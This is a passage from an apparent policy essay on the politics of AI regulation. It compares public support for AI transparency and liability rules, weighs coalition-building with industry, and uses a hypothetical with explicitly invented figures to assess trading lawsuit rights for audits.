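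Voters also like most of the alternatives. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) cites a survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that works on national security and technology, in which 72 percent wanted independent experts to test AI products. GBH's *Most Mass. voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026) reports that Massachusetts voters generally supported nine steps, including reporting urgent safety problems within 24 hours and penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Transparency and liability rules are both popular, so public opinion can't explain why legislators pass transparency rules more often. Wilson's account explains it better, because companies will write to legislators about liability and most of those voters never will.

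### With industry or without it

In *A Coalition For The Future*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht argues that the coalition should include everyone who takes advanced AI seriously, even those who want to build it faster. He supports a "grand bargain" in which safety advocates get federal rules for frontier models and the technology's enthusiasts get preemption of state laws. He thinks both camps believe in AI's potential, and that less thoughtful politicians will push them aside if they keep fighting each other.

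Leicht's coalition would include much of the industry but leave out many consumer and ethics groups. He worries that politicians will use public grief over harm to children to pass laws that solve nothing. He doesn't discuss liability, but preemption could endanger the state tort suits that grieving parents rely on, unless Congress expressly protected those suits. A measure that Leicht's coalition considered common ground could therefore look like a serious loss to Public Citizen.

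Recent bills give his approach some support. SB 315 passed the Illinois House with no votes against after OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. SB 1047, which much of the industry fought, was vetoed even though AIPI's *Poll* of Californians had found 65 percent in favour and 25 percent against. Companies that accept a rule are also more likely to follow it willingly and less likely to challenge it in court.

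But gaining industry's cooperation can require large concessions. Transformer reports that lawmakers in California and New York weakened strict AI bills after negotiations in which industry had a lot of influence. New York's bill lost its audit requirement that way. A company's willingness to comply also matters less for liability than for audits, because an auditor needs the company's help to inspect its systems, while a court can order an unwilling company to pay.

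Advocates have good reason to include industry when they want disclosure or testing, which most large developers can afford and some already do. For liability, they will probably have to win without most developers' support. The declaration shows that they have plenty of other allies, but not that those allies can pass a law. Even with Democrats in control of both chambers of Congress next year, a federal liability bill would need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

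### Trading liability for audits

Advocates could also accept weaker liability in return for audits or disclosure. SB 3444 was a bad version of this trade, and Fathom's certification plan is a better one.

Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends partly on whose losses count. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI systems cause $100 million of harm a year and victims recover $40 million of it in court. A deal introduces audits but abolishes the lawsuits. Better testing reduces the harm by $20 million, but developers take less care once victims can't sue, which adds $10 million back. Total harm falls to $90 million, so society is better off, before counting the cost of the audits and the savings in legal fees. The victims are worse off because their uncompensated losses rise from $60 million to $90 million.

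A catastrophe group might take that deal, particularly if the audits made a disaster less likely. A consumer group would have good reason to refuse, and it would be unfair for the catastrophe group to negotiate on its behalf. The deal would be easier to defend if victims could still sue over ordinary injuries, or if companies had to carry insurance that paid victims without a lawsuit.

Legislators don't always have to trade away victims' rights to get audits. Illinois legislators obtained audits in SB 315 while preserving those rights, and OpenAI supported the bill after disowning the liability shield. The threat of something harsher, such as Ventura's liability bill, may have helped, though there is no direct evidence that it did. If it did help, advocates would gain more by keeping the threat than by trading it away early.

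A liability shield is also hard to repeal. Congress passed Section 230 in 1996 without an expiry date, and it still protects online platforms thirty years later, despite many attempts to repeal it. The shield in SB 3444 would at least have ended if the federal government had adopted overlapping rules, according to BillTrack50 (2026).
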